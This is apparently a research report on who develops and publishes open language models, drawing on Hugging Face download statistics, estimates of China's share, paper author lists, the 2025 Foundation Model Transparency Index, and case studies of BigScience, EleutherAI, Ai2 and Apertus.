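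The index fell after Stable Diffusion appeared, most steeply in early 2024. Longpre and colleagues attribute its rise in 2025 to DeepSeek and Qwen. They show the later values only as a curve, but their list of the ten leading developers allows a rough estimate for models released between August 2024 and August 2025. The squared shares of those ten add up to 0.046, and the other developers, each with at most 2.2 per cent, add at most about 0.010. The index is therefore very low, at about 0.05.

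This calculation credits the uploader, and lmstudio-community alone contributes roughly half of the total. Crediting its downloads to the companies whose models it converts would remove it from the ranking and raise the shares of several companies, so the index could rise or fall.

Downloads are far more concentrated among models than among developers. According to Hugging Face's summer report, 1.5 per cent of the Hub's 2.96 million model repositories account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads, and 85.6 per cent have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. The last figure implies that about 426,000 models have reached 200 downloads. That is half as many as Longpre and colleagues found a year earlier on a smaller Hub, so Hugging Face must have counted either models or downloads differently.

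### Language models alone

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 of the leading open language models released since ChatGPT. It excludes image generators, embedding models and most of the many small derivatives on the Hub. The report grew out of the ATOM Project, a campaign for more investment in American open models.

By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models, which Qwen had overtaken in September 2025, had 476 million. By January 2026, DeepSeek had 128 million and Mistral 124 million. These four companies therefore account for at least 82 per cent of the 2.04 billion downloads that Lambert and Brand assign to the United States, China and Europe. Their squared shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 0.28, more than five times the value for recent models of every kind.

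Developers outside industry account for a very small share of downloads. The non-profit Ai2, one of the few such developers on the list, had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026. Qwen had 153.6 million in February 2026 alone, more than twice as many as the next eight major developers combined.

Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including repeated requests by the same user, so these numbers are not directly comparable with those of Longpre and colleagues. This method favours small models, which automatic tests download most often. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads in their data, and Qwen offers an unusually wide choice of them. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.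 Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47 per cent of downloads.

Lambert and Brand therefore also compare each model with others of similar size and age:

relative adoption = the model's downloads after t days ÷ the tenth-highest downloads in its size class after t days

Among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the tenth-highest download count after one week was 24,000. Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000, about seven times as many, so its score is about 7. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, in a larger class, scored 20 after six months, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. American companies have published few large open models, but at least two, GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, have had very high downloads for their size.

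In August 2026, Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* points out that Hugging Face had counted 2,045 million for the year so far. Downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's own platform, may explain part of the difference. Qwen clearly leads, since Google had 418 million downloads and Meta 227 million on Hugging Face over roughly the same period, according to Zhang (2026), *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

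### Is China's share 17, 41 or 56 per cent?

European models had the most downloads in late 2023, thanks to Mistral, and American models led after the release of Llama 3 in 2024. By March 2025, according to Lambert and Brand, American models had 177 million total downloads, Chinese models 97 million and European models 65 million. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

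China's lead in downloads grew from 23 million to 428 million after August 2025. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the earlier data but not from the data for this period, so automatic traffic may have inflated the lead. China's share of downloads from November 2023 to March 2026 was about 56 per cent, based on their totals.

Longpre and colleagues put China's share of new-model downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 at 17.1 per cent, slightly ahead of the United States at 15.8 per cent. But Hugging Face's spring report puts China's share at 41 per cent. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, that figure covers February 2025 to February 2026, when the American share was 36.5 per cent.

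The periods overlap by about half a year, and China's position improved during 2025. But this can hardly be the main explanation, because the American share is also more than twice as high in the spring report.

The difference more likely comes from models that aren't assigned to a country. To protect privacy, Longpre and colleagues don't assign individual users to countries, and they put many online groups under "international". Models from individual users had 33.8 per cent of the downloads and those from international or online groups had 23.8 per cent, which leaves 42.4 per cent for all countries. China's 17.1 per cent of total downloads is 40 per cent of that remainder, and the American 15.8 per cent is 37 per cent of it, almost exactly the figures in the spring report.

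| Source | Downloads covered | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | all new models, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% | 16% |
| Longpre and colleagues, recalculated | the same, without models that have no country | 40% | 37% |
| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |

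Hugging Face does not explain its calculation. It may have excluded models without a country, or it may have credited them to the country of the base model, as with the Korean user and the German company. It cannot have left them in the total without assigning them a country, because China and the United States together have 77.5 per cent in its figures, and the remaining 22.5 per cent is too small to include the users and online groups that receive about half of all downloads.

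The estimated Chinese share of downloads also depends on which models are counted. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), using the public dashboard from the study by Longpre and colleagues, put it at over 45 per cent for leading recent models. Lambert and Brand's figure is higher because they count only language models, where Qwen is strongest, and include almost no developers without a known headquarters.

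The 56 per cent figure is the most relevant to who trains the open language models that people download, subject to the reservation about automatic traffic. The 17.1 per cent figure is better evidence of how many people outside large organisations publish their own models, most of them built on somebody else's.

### What people build on

Derivatives show which models other developers choose as a starting point. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen was the base for 1 per cent of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69 per cent in February 2026. Llama's share fell from a peak of 44 per cent in August 2024 to 11 per cent. Lambert and Brand count only derivatives with more than five downloads and exclude copies that merely convert a model to GGUF or MLX format. Their count still included spam in at least one month, June 2024.

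The 69 per cent figure covers a single month, in which Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand describe a steadier level of 40 per cent or more since May 2025. Qwen accounts for almost all of China's share of new derivatives, which reached 70 per cent in February. DeepSeek's models are popular too, but few people can afford to fine-tune a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Counts of Qwen derivatives vary by source. Hugging Face reported more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged with Qwen's name. It gave a figure of 151,448 in its summer report, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. By the end of November the Hub had more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's autumn report.

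Most of these derivatives are adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. They are much cheaper to make than full fine-tunes. Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly* table lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives and classes 70 per cent of them as adapters. Qwen had 28,908 fine-tuned derivatives, fewer than Google's 32,433 or the combined 33,112 of Meta's two accounts. In this table, which also includes older models such as Google's BERT, Qwen's lead over its American rivals therefore comes entirely from adapters and compressed copies.

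Large companies build on other developers' models as well. Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD each published more than 200 new open models in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other American company. Many were versions of existing models adapted to the two companies' own chips. The summer report found that most American open models above 100 billion parameters that year were derivatives of Chinese ones. Counting by base model instead of by uploader would credit these to Chinese companies rather than American ones.

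### What downloads miss

It is hard to tell from download counts how many people use a model. A hospital that downloads a model once and uses it for thousands of patients a day may count as a single download, as may a cloud company that serves its own copy to millions of customers. A test program that downloads the same model every morning counts hundreds of times a year, even after Longpre and colleagues' daily limit. Coding agents now download models from the Hub too, which makes the number of people even harder to estimate.

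Some evidence of actual use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models and records the tokens they process. Among the ten most used open models there each month, the Chinese share rose from 2.8 per cent to over 70 per cent in 14 months, which supports the shift Lambert and Brand found in downloads. But the ranking of developers differs from the ranking by downloads. DeepSeek led in January 2026 with 31.1 per cent of tokens, although Qwen had several times as many downloads. Xiaomi reached 27.2 per cent with a single model released the month before, and Llama had fallen to zero.

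Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter data because its customers and selection of models are limited, and because it attracts extra traffic for models that have no API elsewhere. The data also excludes models that people run on their own computers.

The Hub's records also omit downloads from other platforms, such as ModelScope, and models that developers have deleted or made private. The largest omission is closed models, which account for about 80 per cent of all usage, according to research that Longpre and colleagues cite.

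## What developers' own papers and disclosures show

Download counts leave out closed models, but a closed model's developer may still publish a paper naming the people who built it. Author lists show that some models that carry one organisation's name were built by several. The papers reveal less about how developers built the models, because most companies now disclose little about their training data, computing power or code.

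### Models with and without a paper

Xu and colleagues looked for the original paper behind each of the 201 language models in their sample. They found one for 100 of the 147 open models (68 per cent) and 34 of the 54 closed ones (63 per cent). Developers were thus almost as likely to publish a paper for a closed model as for an open one.

The 67 models without a paper, about a third of the total, probably differ systematically from the rest. A small team that fine-tunes an existing model has little reason to write a paper, and a company in a hurry may prefer a blog post. Any study of paper authors therefore leaves out much of the quick, cheap work and some of the commercial work.

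Xu and colleagues collected the papers to study the teams behind the models, but they don't report how many authors the papers had or where those authors worked. They conclude that elite organisations, such as large technology companies and start-ups, mostly drive the training of language models. Their only figures on this are counts of developers by sector, in which companies make up barely more than half.

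### Four author lists

Technical reports differ widely in how many people they name. The table compares Google's report on Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek's on DeepSeek-R1, Ai2's on its first OLMo model and the BigScience paper on BLOOM.

| Report | Type of model | People named | Affiliations | How it credits them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | closed, from a company | more than 3,000 | Google | one long list |
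| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | open-weight, from a company | about 200 | DeepSeek | 18 core contributors, then everyone else |
| OLMo (2024) | open-source, from a research institute | 43 | Ai2 and four universities | by task |
| BLOOM (2022) | open-weight, from an open initiative | nearly 400 | organisations in many countries | by working group |

The order of names in the Gemini report does not reflect how much each person contributed. The initials of the first few dozen authors' first names spell out a joke about Gemini models thinking and getting back to you in a flash. DeepSeek lists the people in each of its two groups alphabetically and marks those who have since left. Its report on DeepSeek-V3, published a month earlier, also names the people who labelled data and those who handled business and compliance.

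The OLMo paper lists who worked on the training data, who trained the model and who evaluated it. Its authors come from Ai2, the University of Washington, Yale, New York University and Carnegie Mellon. Several, including the senior researchers Noah Smith and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, work at both Ai2 and the University of Washington. A registry that lists OLMo only under Ai2 leaves out the universities' contribution.

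The length of an author list depends on the developer's rules for inclusion as well as the size of the team. Google's list is nearly five times as long as the other three combined, so counting authors would give Google more than 80 per cent of the credit for these four models. Giving each paper one point, divided equally among its authors, avoids this, but someone who trained the model for a year then gets the same fraction as someone who advised on one experiment.

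### Whose model is Llemma?

Xu and colleagues credit the mathematics model Llemma to Princeton University, as do Sapkota, Raza and Karkee (2025) in *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility*, a review of 112 language models. But only two of the Llemma paper's nine authors, Zhangir Azerbayev and Jia Deng, listed Princeton as an affiliation. Azerbayev also listed the non-profit EleutherAI, as did Hailey Schoelkopf and Stella Biderman. The other authors were at the universities of Toronto, Cambridge and Washington, Carnegie Mellon, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute.

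Llemma can be attributed to a university, a non-profit or a company, depending on the method. If each of its nine authors counts as one, and anyone with two affiliations is split between them, EleutherAI gets 2.5 authors and Princeton gets 1.5. The weights are on Hugging Face under EleutherAI's account, so counting downloads by uploader also attributes the model to EleutherAI. Counting them by base model attributes it to Meta.

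Xu and colleagues describe Llemma as a continuation of LLaMA 2, while Sapkota and colleagues say it builds on Code Llama. Both are right in a sense, because Meta made Code Llama by training LLaMA 2 further on code.

The Llemma paper, from October 2023, lists Albert Jiang, one of its nine authors, as a Cambridge researcher. That same month, Jiang was first author on the paper for Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral. Studies that sort people by affiliation would count Jiang as a university author on the first paper and a company author on the second.

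### Who writes the research papers

Universities write most AI research papers, but companies build most of the notable models. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 English-language AI publications in computer science for 2024. Of those with known author affiliations, 68.1 per cent came from universities, 12.4 per cent from government institutions, 11.5 per cent from companies and 4.6 per cent from non-profits.

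These percentages leave out many papers. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39 per cent of the 2024 publications, usually because an author's institution was missing or incomplete, and it excluded papers with unknown affiliations from the figures by sector. Because of gaps like these, *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses affiliations extracted directly from the PDFs of conference papers.

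Stanford HAI also found that companies produced 17 of the 100 most cited AI publications of 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. Companies may now withhold more of their important results, or publish more of them with universities, since joint papers are counted in a separate category. Google had authors on seven of the 2024 papers, one more than the total for all companies, so it must have written at least one with another sector. The 2024 list may change as newer papers gather citations.

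All these figures cover AI as a whole. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) examines language model papers from 77 leading computer science conferences and finds that universities have become more prominent alongside companies. This is compatible with the registries, where universities have almost disappeared from the list of notable models, because most papers about language models do not introduce a new one.

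Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) found 5,752 publications for *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* by searching for phrases such as "large language model" and names such as BERT and ChatGPT. Their collection therefore includes work that applies language models to diagnosing patients, planning for emergencies and finding defects in buildings. A hospital team's paper on using BERT to analyse medical records counts as one publication, as does the Google paper that introduced BERT.

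Many researchers also study models they could not have built. Xu and colleagues found 6,198 arXiv papers up to June 2024 that named a specific language model in the title or abstract. Of these, 2,982 named only closed models, 2,283 named only open ones and 933 named both, so 63 per cent named at least one closed model. Universities' large share of publications is therefore weak evidence that they train language models as well as study them.

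### Researchers who change sector

The best long-run figures on movement between sectors are for new PhDs. According to Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index, which used an annual survey of computer science departments, about 41 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to companies in 2011 and 42 per cent to universities. In 2022, 71 per cent went to companies and 20 per cent to universities. Few researchers moved from companies to universities, making up 13 per cent of new AI faculty in 2019 and 7 per cent in 2022.

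The survey covers every branch of AI and only two countries, so it doesn't show how many people left universities to build language models. Author lists give some examples. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 has 31 authors, all at OpenAI, though Jared Kaplan was also at Johns Hopkins University. Six of the 31, including Kaplan, helped found Anthropic in 2021. Meta's LLaMA paper has 14 authors, two of whom, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, helped found Mistral in 2023.

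Most of these moves were from one company to another, within the same sector. University researchers who assess the companies can also go to work for them. Kevin Klyman, a Stanford researcher who helped lead the latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The scores were already final, and a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

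### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The index measures how much companies disclose about their main models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 questions, which they call indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information, and nothing otherwise. The indicators fall into three groups:

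- 34 on the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power
- 30 on the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company released it
- 36 on what happens afterwards, such as how many people use the model and how the company enforces its rules

Publishing the weights earns one point, the same as publishing a change log, so a company can release its model to everyone and still score very low.

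Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for another six from public documents, with help from an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude 4. Two people then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 cases and settled the others by discussion. Finally, the companies could correct the results or disclose more, after which scores rose by an average of 9.71 points.

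A score depends partly on a company's willingness to take part. The seven companies that submitted reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Companies that disclose more may be more willing to submit a report, but some of the others might also have scored higher if they had submitted one. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple are among the companies that declined and received no score. The index excludes universities and non-profits, so it cannot show whether they disclose more than companies do.

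### The scores

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average company score of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by the business software company Writer with 72 and the Israeli company AI21 Labs with 66. Amazon scored 39 and Mistral 18. Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14 each.

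The next table shows the total scores of eight developers and the percentage of points each earned on five topics. "Open" and "closed" refer to the main model the researchers assessed, such as Claude 4 for Anthropic and DeepSeek-R1 for DeepSeek.

| Developer | Weights | Total score | Basic facts about the model | Properties of the training data | Computing power | Risks | Safety measures in the model |
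|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | open | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Writer | closed | 72 | 75% | 40% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Anthropic | closed | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | closed | 41 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| OpenAI | closed | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | open | 32 | 75% | 20% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | open | 31 | 75% | 20% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
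| Alibaba | open | 26 | 75% | 20% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Wan and colleagues also give scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only the higher figures in the table are consistent with their average.

The five companies with open models scored 50 on average, and the eight with closed models scored 35. IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of this difference. The median, which a single very high score affects less, is 32 for the open group and 37 for the closed group. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the three best-known open developers in the index, averaged 30.

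The split between open and closed is also rather crude. Mistral counts as closed because its main model at the time, Mistral Medium 3, was available only through an API, even though the company has published the weights of many other models. All these models date from May 2025 or earlier, and most of the companies have since replaced theirs.

A developer's customers may affect its score more than whether its models are open. The three companies with the highest scores all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks and so wants to know how the developer made it. But Amazon, which they also class as selling to businesses, scored slightly below average.

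### Why the average rose and then fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Neither change is a simple measure of how much companies disclosed.

In 2023, the researchers relied on information that companies had already published. In 2024, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, in which the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The set of companies in the index also changed, growing from ten to 14. The rise reflects new disclosures, but companies made many of them in response to the researchers' questions.

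In 2025, the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55 new ones. They also made several harder to meet. For example, a company could previously get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but must now list the capabilities it deliberately trained for after pretraining. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost many points.

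Harder questions do not fully explain the changes in scores. IBM's and Writer's scores rose, while Mistral's fell by 37 points. Meta's fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. The share of companies contacted by the researchers that submitted reports also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped submitting them.

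Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Such cases are better evidence of a real decline than the 17-point fall in the average.

### Training code and data

According to Stanford HAI, developers released open-source training code for only four of the 95 notable models of 2025 and withheld it for 80. In 2020, the two groups were about equal in size. Of the 13 companies Wan and colleagues studied, five had published the weights of their main model, but only IBM had published code that others could use to train its model.

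Companies are most secretive about data. On average, the 13 companies earned 15 per cent of the points for describing properties of their training data, such as size and languages, and 26 per cent of those for computing power. Eight earned no points for data properties. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also withheld parameter counts and training times for some of their most expensive models. The largest reported models have stayed at about a trillion parameters for three years, but this may only be because the developers of larger models have stopped reporting their size.

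Open models have also become less transparent about their training data. Longpre and colleagues recorded whether people could obtain the training data of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. The table shows each group's share of downloads.

| Training data | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
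| Not disclosed | 9.8 | 23.4 | 31.6 | 43.1 |

The columns do not add up to 100 because some models fit none of these groups. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded models with undisclosed data more often than models with available data.

Part of the decline comes from the shift away from models that embed or classify text, such as BERT. Developers often trained these models on public collections. Most of the shift had happened by 2023, so it could explain much of the first drop in the share of downloads with available data. By 2025, that share had fallen by almost 19 more points, while the older models' share of downloads had fallen by only another six. The later drop probably has more to do with developers' secrecy about newer models, although the figures cover image and sound models as well as language models.

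Longpre and colleagues call the models with available training data "truly open source", a looser standard than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires the training code. Available training data is also easier to find among all popular downloads than among the prominent new releases that Mozilla examined.

Labels are also a poor guide to what developers release. Sapkota and colleagues found that developers of models described as open source often withhold the training data, the code or both. Their review calls Meta's LLaMA open-source in one paragraph and open-weight in the next.

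### Weights without data, and safety reports without weights

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can count its parameters and examine its architecture, which probably helps explain why DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned 75 per cent of the points for basic facts about the model. But the weights do not include a list of the training texts, and it is very hard to reconstruct one from them. All three companies disclosed the size of their training data but earned no other points for its properties.

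They disclosed even less about safety. Alibaba earned no points for describing its model's risks or the measures it took against them. DeepSeek earned none for monitoring how people use its model after release. DeepSeek cannot observe copies that run on other people's computers, but it could report on how people use its models through its own app and API.

Anthropic and OpenAI show the opposite pattern. Both scored zero on training data properties and computing power, but 60 per cent on risks and 80 per cent on safety measures. Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4, about 120 pages long, describes how the model behaved in tests for deception and for help with biological weapons, but does not give the number of parameters.

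OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 credits people by team, so readers can see who worked on pretraining and who worked on evaluation. But it gives no details of the architecture, hardware, dataset construction or training method, as Fan and colleagues note. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

A company can keep its weights private and still explain how it built its model. Writer, for example, fully disclosed its computing power, energy use and water use, while most of the companies with open weights did not. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, so companies may score better on that topic in later editions.

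A long safety report is also hard for outsiders to check. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time. Only IBM also published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. None of the 13 disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its capability test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from questions the model had already seen.

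## Case studies of builders outside the large companies

For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects, usually for 30 to 60 minutes each, about who took part, who made the decisions and what they hoped to gain. The interviews address how a team without a large company's money gets a language model trained, which is hard to tell from author lists or transparency scores.

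### How the researchers chose 14 projects

The researchers started with text-generation models on Hugging Face that other people had adapted more than 100 times, and kept the 250 with the most downloads over the previous 30 days. They sorted the developers by type, used downloads and discussion threads as rough signs of activity, and looked for a varied group willing to talk. Five of the 14 projects came from this list. It lacked community-driven projects, so the researchers added nine others, including the best-known volunteer efforts.

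Four of the 14 belong to companies: Meta, Ant Group, Hugging Face and SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank. Three belong to research institutes: Ai2, AI Singapore and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The National Library of Norway is a public body, and OpenGPT-X is a German research consortium. The other five are volunteer or non-profit efforts: EleutherAI, BigScience, Poland's SpeakLeash Foundation, the African-language group Masakhane, and Cohere for AI, Cohere's non-profit arm.

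Several groups in the sample adapt other developers' models. For example, SpeakLeash built its Bielik models on Mistral 7B, and Masakhane's Lugha-Llama started from Llama 3.1. The sample therefore covers ways of collaborating on open models, and only some of the groups have trained a large model from scratch.

### Who decides

Linåker and colleagues found five ways of organising a project:

- one company, as with Meta's Llama
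- one research institute, as with Ai2's OLMo or AI Singapore's SEA-LION
- several institutions under a joint agreement, as with OpenGPT-X, in which ten German organisations divided up the work
- volunteers around a non-profit, as with EleutherAI
- volunteers around a company, as with BigScience

The non-profit and company categories overlap. The paper lists Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere for AI with more than 3,000 contributors, under non-profits in its results and under companies in its discussion.

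Volunteers had less control than the word "grassroots" suggests. BigScience had working groups for data, modelling and other subjects, but only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and Hugging Face's chief science officer had the final say. SpeakLeash's founders make the critical decisions about training Bielik. EleutherAI's staff control the two software libraries that other developers rely on, while volunteers run their own projects on its chat server.

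Outside contributors mostly provide data, tests and adaptations. SpeakLeash's community, for instance, gave more than 60,000 responses to surveys about toxic language. Pretraining usually stays with a small team, partly because few people know how to do it. SpeakLeash's interviewee doubted that Poland had many more experts at that level than the foundation already employed. Ai2's interviewee said that partners have to join before the experiments begin, because one who joins later could change the whole plan.

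### Why people take part

Many of the reasons were public-spirited. SpeakLeash, Masakhane and SCB 10X wanted models that worked well in languages that large developers had neglected. EleutherAI, BigScience and OpenGPT-X all set out to recreate OpenAI's early GPT models in the open. Taxpayers had paid for the 800,000 GPU hours used for OpenGPT-X's Teuken-7B (a GPU hour is one graphics chip running for one hour), and the project's interviewee thought the public should get something back.

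Builders also had self-interested reasons to work openly. An SCB 10X interviewee pointed out that nobody knows how good a company's private model is. BAAI uses its open releases to recruit researchers who might otherwise go to industry, and Masakhane's interviewee noted that open work brings academics more citations.

The study can't show how common each motive is. Linåker and colleagues also acknowledge that people have some reason to mention the nobler motives when they talk about their own project. The researchers spoke only to developers, so they heard nothing from volunteers who had given up. One of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, and the BigScience interviewee seems to work there too, judging by a remark about the software "we" publish.

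### Five cases

The table compares four builders from the earlier sections with South Korea's national programme. EPFL and ETH Zurich are Switzerland's two federal universities of technology, and CSCS is its national supercomputing centre.

| Project | Who started it | Who paid | Whose computers | People | What it released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience (2021–2022) | Hugging Face | the French state and Hugging Face | Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer | over 1,000 volunteers and 12 to 45 full-time Hugging Face staff | weights, code, part of the data |
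| EleutherAI (since 2020) | three volunteers | companies and individual donors | Google, CoreWeave, Stability AI | a small staff and many volunteers | weights, code, data, checkpoints |
| Ai2's OLMo (since 2024) | Ai2 | Paul Allen's estate and foundation, the US government, Nvidia | a public supercomputer in Finland, commercial clusters | 43 authors on the first paper | weights, code, data, checkpoints |
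| Apertus (since 2025) | EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS | CSCS and the ETH Board | Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer | researchers, engineers and students from across Switzerland | weights, code, data |
| South Korea's programme (since 2025) | the Ministry of Science and ICT | the government and the companies | chips from the government and the companies | staff of the companies and their partners | mainly weights |

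### BigScience and EleutherAI

Hugging Face sent 200 to 300 invitations to join BigScience and then opened it to everyone. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries took part, well over twice the number listed as authors on the paper about the project's language model, BLOOM. The operators of the Jean Zay supercomputer had invited the project to use it, and training BLOOM there took about 1.1 million GPU hours. BLOOM came out in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, under a licence that forbids certain uses.

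BigScience then ended without producing a larger successor. Its contributors took code and techniques to Mistral and Cohere, according to the project's interviewee, and Hugging Face used the experience to improve its Hub and software libraries. EleutherAI's interviewee said the project's committees took a lot of time and produced compromises rather than agreement.

EleutherAI has lasted longer, mostly by taking on smaller projects. Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black started it on the chat service Discord in 2020. The group had no computers of its own, so it trained GPT-J on chips from Google in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave in 2022. It became a non-profit institute in early 2023 with money from Stability AI, Hugging Face, the design company Canva and others. By then Gao had joined OpenAI, and Leahy and Black had helped found Conjecture, a safety start-up.

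EleutherAI's Pythia models of 2023 have up to 12 billion parameters. Their published checkpoints let researchers study how a model changes during training. In June 2025, EleutherAI and more than ten partners released Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. They also published the text, called the Common Pile. Part of it was used to train Apertus, according to heise online's *Apertus tested*.

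EleutherAI's tools may now matter more than its models. The interviewee from EleutherAI estimated that thousands of people or organisations use its evaluation library in their products and services, and that dozens use its training library. The staff are short of time and sometimes ask whoever suggests a new project to lead it.

### The Allen Institute for AI

Ai2 has had a much richer patron than EleutherAI. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it in 2014, and Allen's company, and later his estate, paid for most of its work. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded it $152 million in money and equipment over five years to build open models for scientific research. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI lands $152M from Nvidia and NSF to lead national AI project* describes the award as a way to rely less on the Allen estate.

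In 2026 Ai2 lost several leaders. Chief executive Ali Farhadi left for Microsoft, as did Hanna Hajishirzi, who led both OLMo and the $152 million project, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI for Suleyman's superintelligence team*. Both kept their posts at the University of Washington. By August, Farhadi was leading Microsoft's effort to build its own frontier models, as Foley reports in *Microsoft 2.5* (2026).

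Ai2's main funder was changing how it awarded money at the same time. The Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen had planned, used to give Ai2 an overall sum each year but is now moving to funding separate proposals. People familiar with the change expect the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building open foundation models, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers for Suleyman's AI team*. When Farhadi resigned, GeekWire reported Ai2's statement that all its 2026 programmes were fully funded and that the $152 million award was unaffected.

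Ai2's newest base models are the five small Olmicro models of 30 November 2026. A day later it published *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, about a research agent with 4 billion parameters. Iz Beltagy was leading research on Olmo by the summer, according to Ai2's August 2026 newsletter. In the same newsletter, Ai2 announced that Hugging Face would roughly triple Ai2's free storage for models and data, to almost two petabytes.

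According to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026), Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits in November to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for climate projections. The grant shows that Ai2 can still raise money, but it funds the kind of applied work that Ai2's main funder also seems to prefer, not a new language model.

### Apertus

Apertus appeared in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU hours on Alps, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, though this total also covers research on other models. The total is more than 12 times the GPU hours used to train Teuken-7B. The developers published the weights, code and training data, and tried to remove text from websites whose owners had since opted out of having it collected.

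Some early users called the Swiss model Apertus unusable. A year later it had more than 4 million downloads, at least 70 known deployments and over 100 derivatives, as Ibrahim reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). The canton of Ticino is moving to Apertus for translating administrative documents, which can contain personal details that officials would rather not send to a foreign company. AI Singapore used Apertus for a version of SEA-LION because it wanted to know exactly what was in the training data.

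The model's quality is still a problem. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website calls it competitive with top open models of similar size, but the team's own benchmarks show the 70-billion-parameter version well behind such models in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus for a public information service and has not yet used it for clients. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project never aimed to compete with companies' frontier models.

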